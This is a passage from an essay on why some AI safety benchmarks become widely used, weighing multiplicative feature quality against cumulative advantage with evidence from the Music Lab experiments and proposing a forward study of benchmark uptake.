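MACHIAVELLI and WMDP are the most similar pair of safety benchmarks whose uptake is known. They came out about a year apart and share several authors besides Hendrycks. WMDP has had more use and is easier to run, which fits the view that design matters, but it also covers a subject included in companies' safety policies and came with a method and training documents. The difference in use shows that a well-known author isn't enough to make a benchmark popular. However, we can't tell from this pair which of the other differences mattered, or how an identical WMDP from an unknown group would have done.

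### When causes multiply

In their Center for AI Safety essay, Hendrycks and Woodside suggest two ways in which causes could combine to make a few benchmarks far more popular than the rest. One is that a benchmark's qualities multiply. Suppose each of the five proposed features gets a rating from 0 to 1, and a benchmark's use is proportional to the product:

- All five at 0.9: 0.9⁵ = 0.59
- Four at 0.9 and one at 0.1: 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.07

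One bad feature cuts use by almost 90%. If use depended on the average rating instead, the same change would lower use only from 0.9 to 0.74.

Use can also become concentrated in a few benchmarks without luck or reputation if the effects of design features multiply. Suppose there are 32 benchmarks, one for each way of rating five features either 0.9 or 0.3. If use is proportional to the product of the ratings, the best six benchmarks get 63% of all use. If it is proportional to the average rating, those six get 25%. Ott and colleagues found roughly the kind of concentration that multiplication produces, so a heavily skewed distribution doesn't show that success is arbitrary.

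### When early use brings later use

Hendrycks and Woodside also suggest that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to gain further users. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. It makes sense for benchmarks because a score is more useful when there are other scores to compare it with. Huang and colleagues suspected that researchers kept using AdvBench for this reason.

Suppose two identical benchmarks have one user each. Ninety-eight more researchers then arrive one at a time, and each chooses a benchmark with a probability equal to its current share of users. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either, but the benchmark they choose then has a two-thirds chance of getting the next user. By the end, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. There is therefore a 40% chance that one benchmark has at least four times as many users as the other, despite being no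 better. If each researcher had tossed a coin instead, a split that uneven would practically never happen.

### The Music Lab experiment

Cumulative advantage is hard to test for in real life because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several histories at the same time. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They rated each song they heard and could download it for free.

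The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar people, differences between them had to come from chance and from participants influencing one another.

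The second experiment made popularity more visible by listing the most downloaded songs first. The numbers below are for the eight worlds and come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Order of songs | Random | Most downloaded first |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
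| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

In the second experiment's independent group, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19. Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, The New York Times, 2007) gives the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

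Quality still mattered a lot. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. In the later experiment *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers showed participants a reversed popularity ranking. Most songs' false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery could happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, they give others a reason to do the same.

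Cumulative advantage may affect benchmarks more than songs, because researchers need scores they can compare with other people's, whereas people can enjoy a song that nobody else listens to. But researchers also have to get a benchmark working, so early popularity does little for one they can't run. Music Lab shows that cumulative advantage can make popularity harder to predict, but we can't infer from it how large this effect is for benchmarks.

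A third experiment suggests one way to reduce the role of luck. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 mostly older people, who listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four. The songs' success was about as unequal as before but seemed more predictable, perhaps because good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. If coding agents make it easy to try ten benchmarks before choosing one, good benchmarks from unknown groups might have a better chance too.

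### What successes can't teach

Most advice on making benchmarks, such as Wei's recommendation to use a single-number metric, comes from looking at successful ones. But successful benchmarks may share a feature only because it is common among all benchmarks. If 80% of all benchmarks had a single-number metric, which is roughly the share of safety benchmarks that rely on pass rates, five picked at random would all have one about a third of the time. Wei also remarks that most great evals have atrocious names, but this is not evidence that bad names attract users.

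Advice based on what successful benchmarks have in common can mislead, and how much depends on how success works. If qualities multiply, so that a benchmark needs all of them, the most successful benchmarks will be good at everything that matters. A list of their common features will include the right ones, along with some irrelevant ones such as bad names, but it won't show that a benchmark lacking only one of the right features can fail. If success comes from cumulative advantage, where early use attracts more use, some of the features may just belong to whichever benchmarks got lucky early, and the list might be different if history were rerun.

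Hendrycks and Woodside advise benchmark makers to copy successful benchmarks as far as possible, even when nobody knows why a particular feature helps. This makes sense if a benchmark's success depends on the product of its qualities, because lacking any one of them could make it fail. But if early luck decides which benchmarks succeed, makers may be copying features that didn't contribute to that success.

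Datasets that few people use are common but easy to overlook. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that 83% of the datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024. Including them in a comparison helps, but it doesn't show why other datasets became popular. According to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), the 31% of Hugging Face datasets with written documentation got 95% of the downloads, or about 40 times as many per dataset as the others. Documentation may attract users, but people may also write it because their dataset is already popular.

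### A forward test

A better study would record each benchmark's features before anyone knew how popular it would become. Researchers could take every safety benchmark released in one year. Solanke and Röttger and colleagues counted roughly 40 to 60 in the busiest years. Raters who hadn't seen the authors' names would score the five features at release. The researchers would also record the authors' h-indexes and, after three months, the number of outside users. After two years, they would count the outside groups that had published results using each benchmark.

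| Explanation | What should predict use after two years |
|---|---|
| Features add up | The average of the five ratings |
| Features multiply | The product of the five ratings |
| Reputation | The authors' prominence, among benchmarks with similar ratings |
| Cumulative advantage | Early use, among benchmarks with similar ratings and similarly prominent authors |

Benchmarks with four good features and one bad one would be the most useful for comparing the first two explanations. With good features rated 0.9 and the bad one 0.1, such a benchmark should get 82% as much use as one with five good features if use is proportional to the average of the ratings, but 11% as much if it is proportional to their product.

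Early use is harder to interpret, because the first users may have noticed a quality that the raters missed. To rule this out, the maintainers of an evaluation framework could pick half of the new benchmarks at random, run them on current models and publish the scores. If outsiders later used those benchmarks more than the other half, the early scores would be the likely cause. The maintainers would have to make the code equally easy to run for both halves, because otherwise the experiment would also measure the effect of saving later users work.

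The main difficulty is sample size. If a tenth of benchmarks normally get used and a head start doubled that to a fifth, the study would need about 200 benchmarks in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about twice as many as Solanke's whole catalogue. It would help to count each benchmark's outside users instead of only recording whether it had any, to combine several years of releases, or to include capability benchmarks.

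If none of the ratings predicted uptake, that wouldn't prove that success was due to luck. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) discuss a similar problem in sociology, where models had predicted young people's life outcomes poorly and researchers wondered whether such outcomes were unpredictable. They argue that researchers need to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information, before drawing that conclusion. A forward test of benchmarks could easily have both problems.
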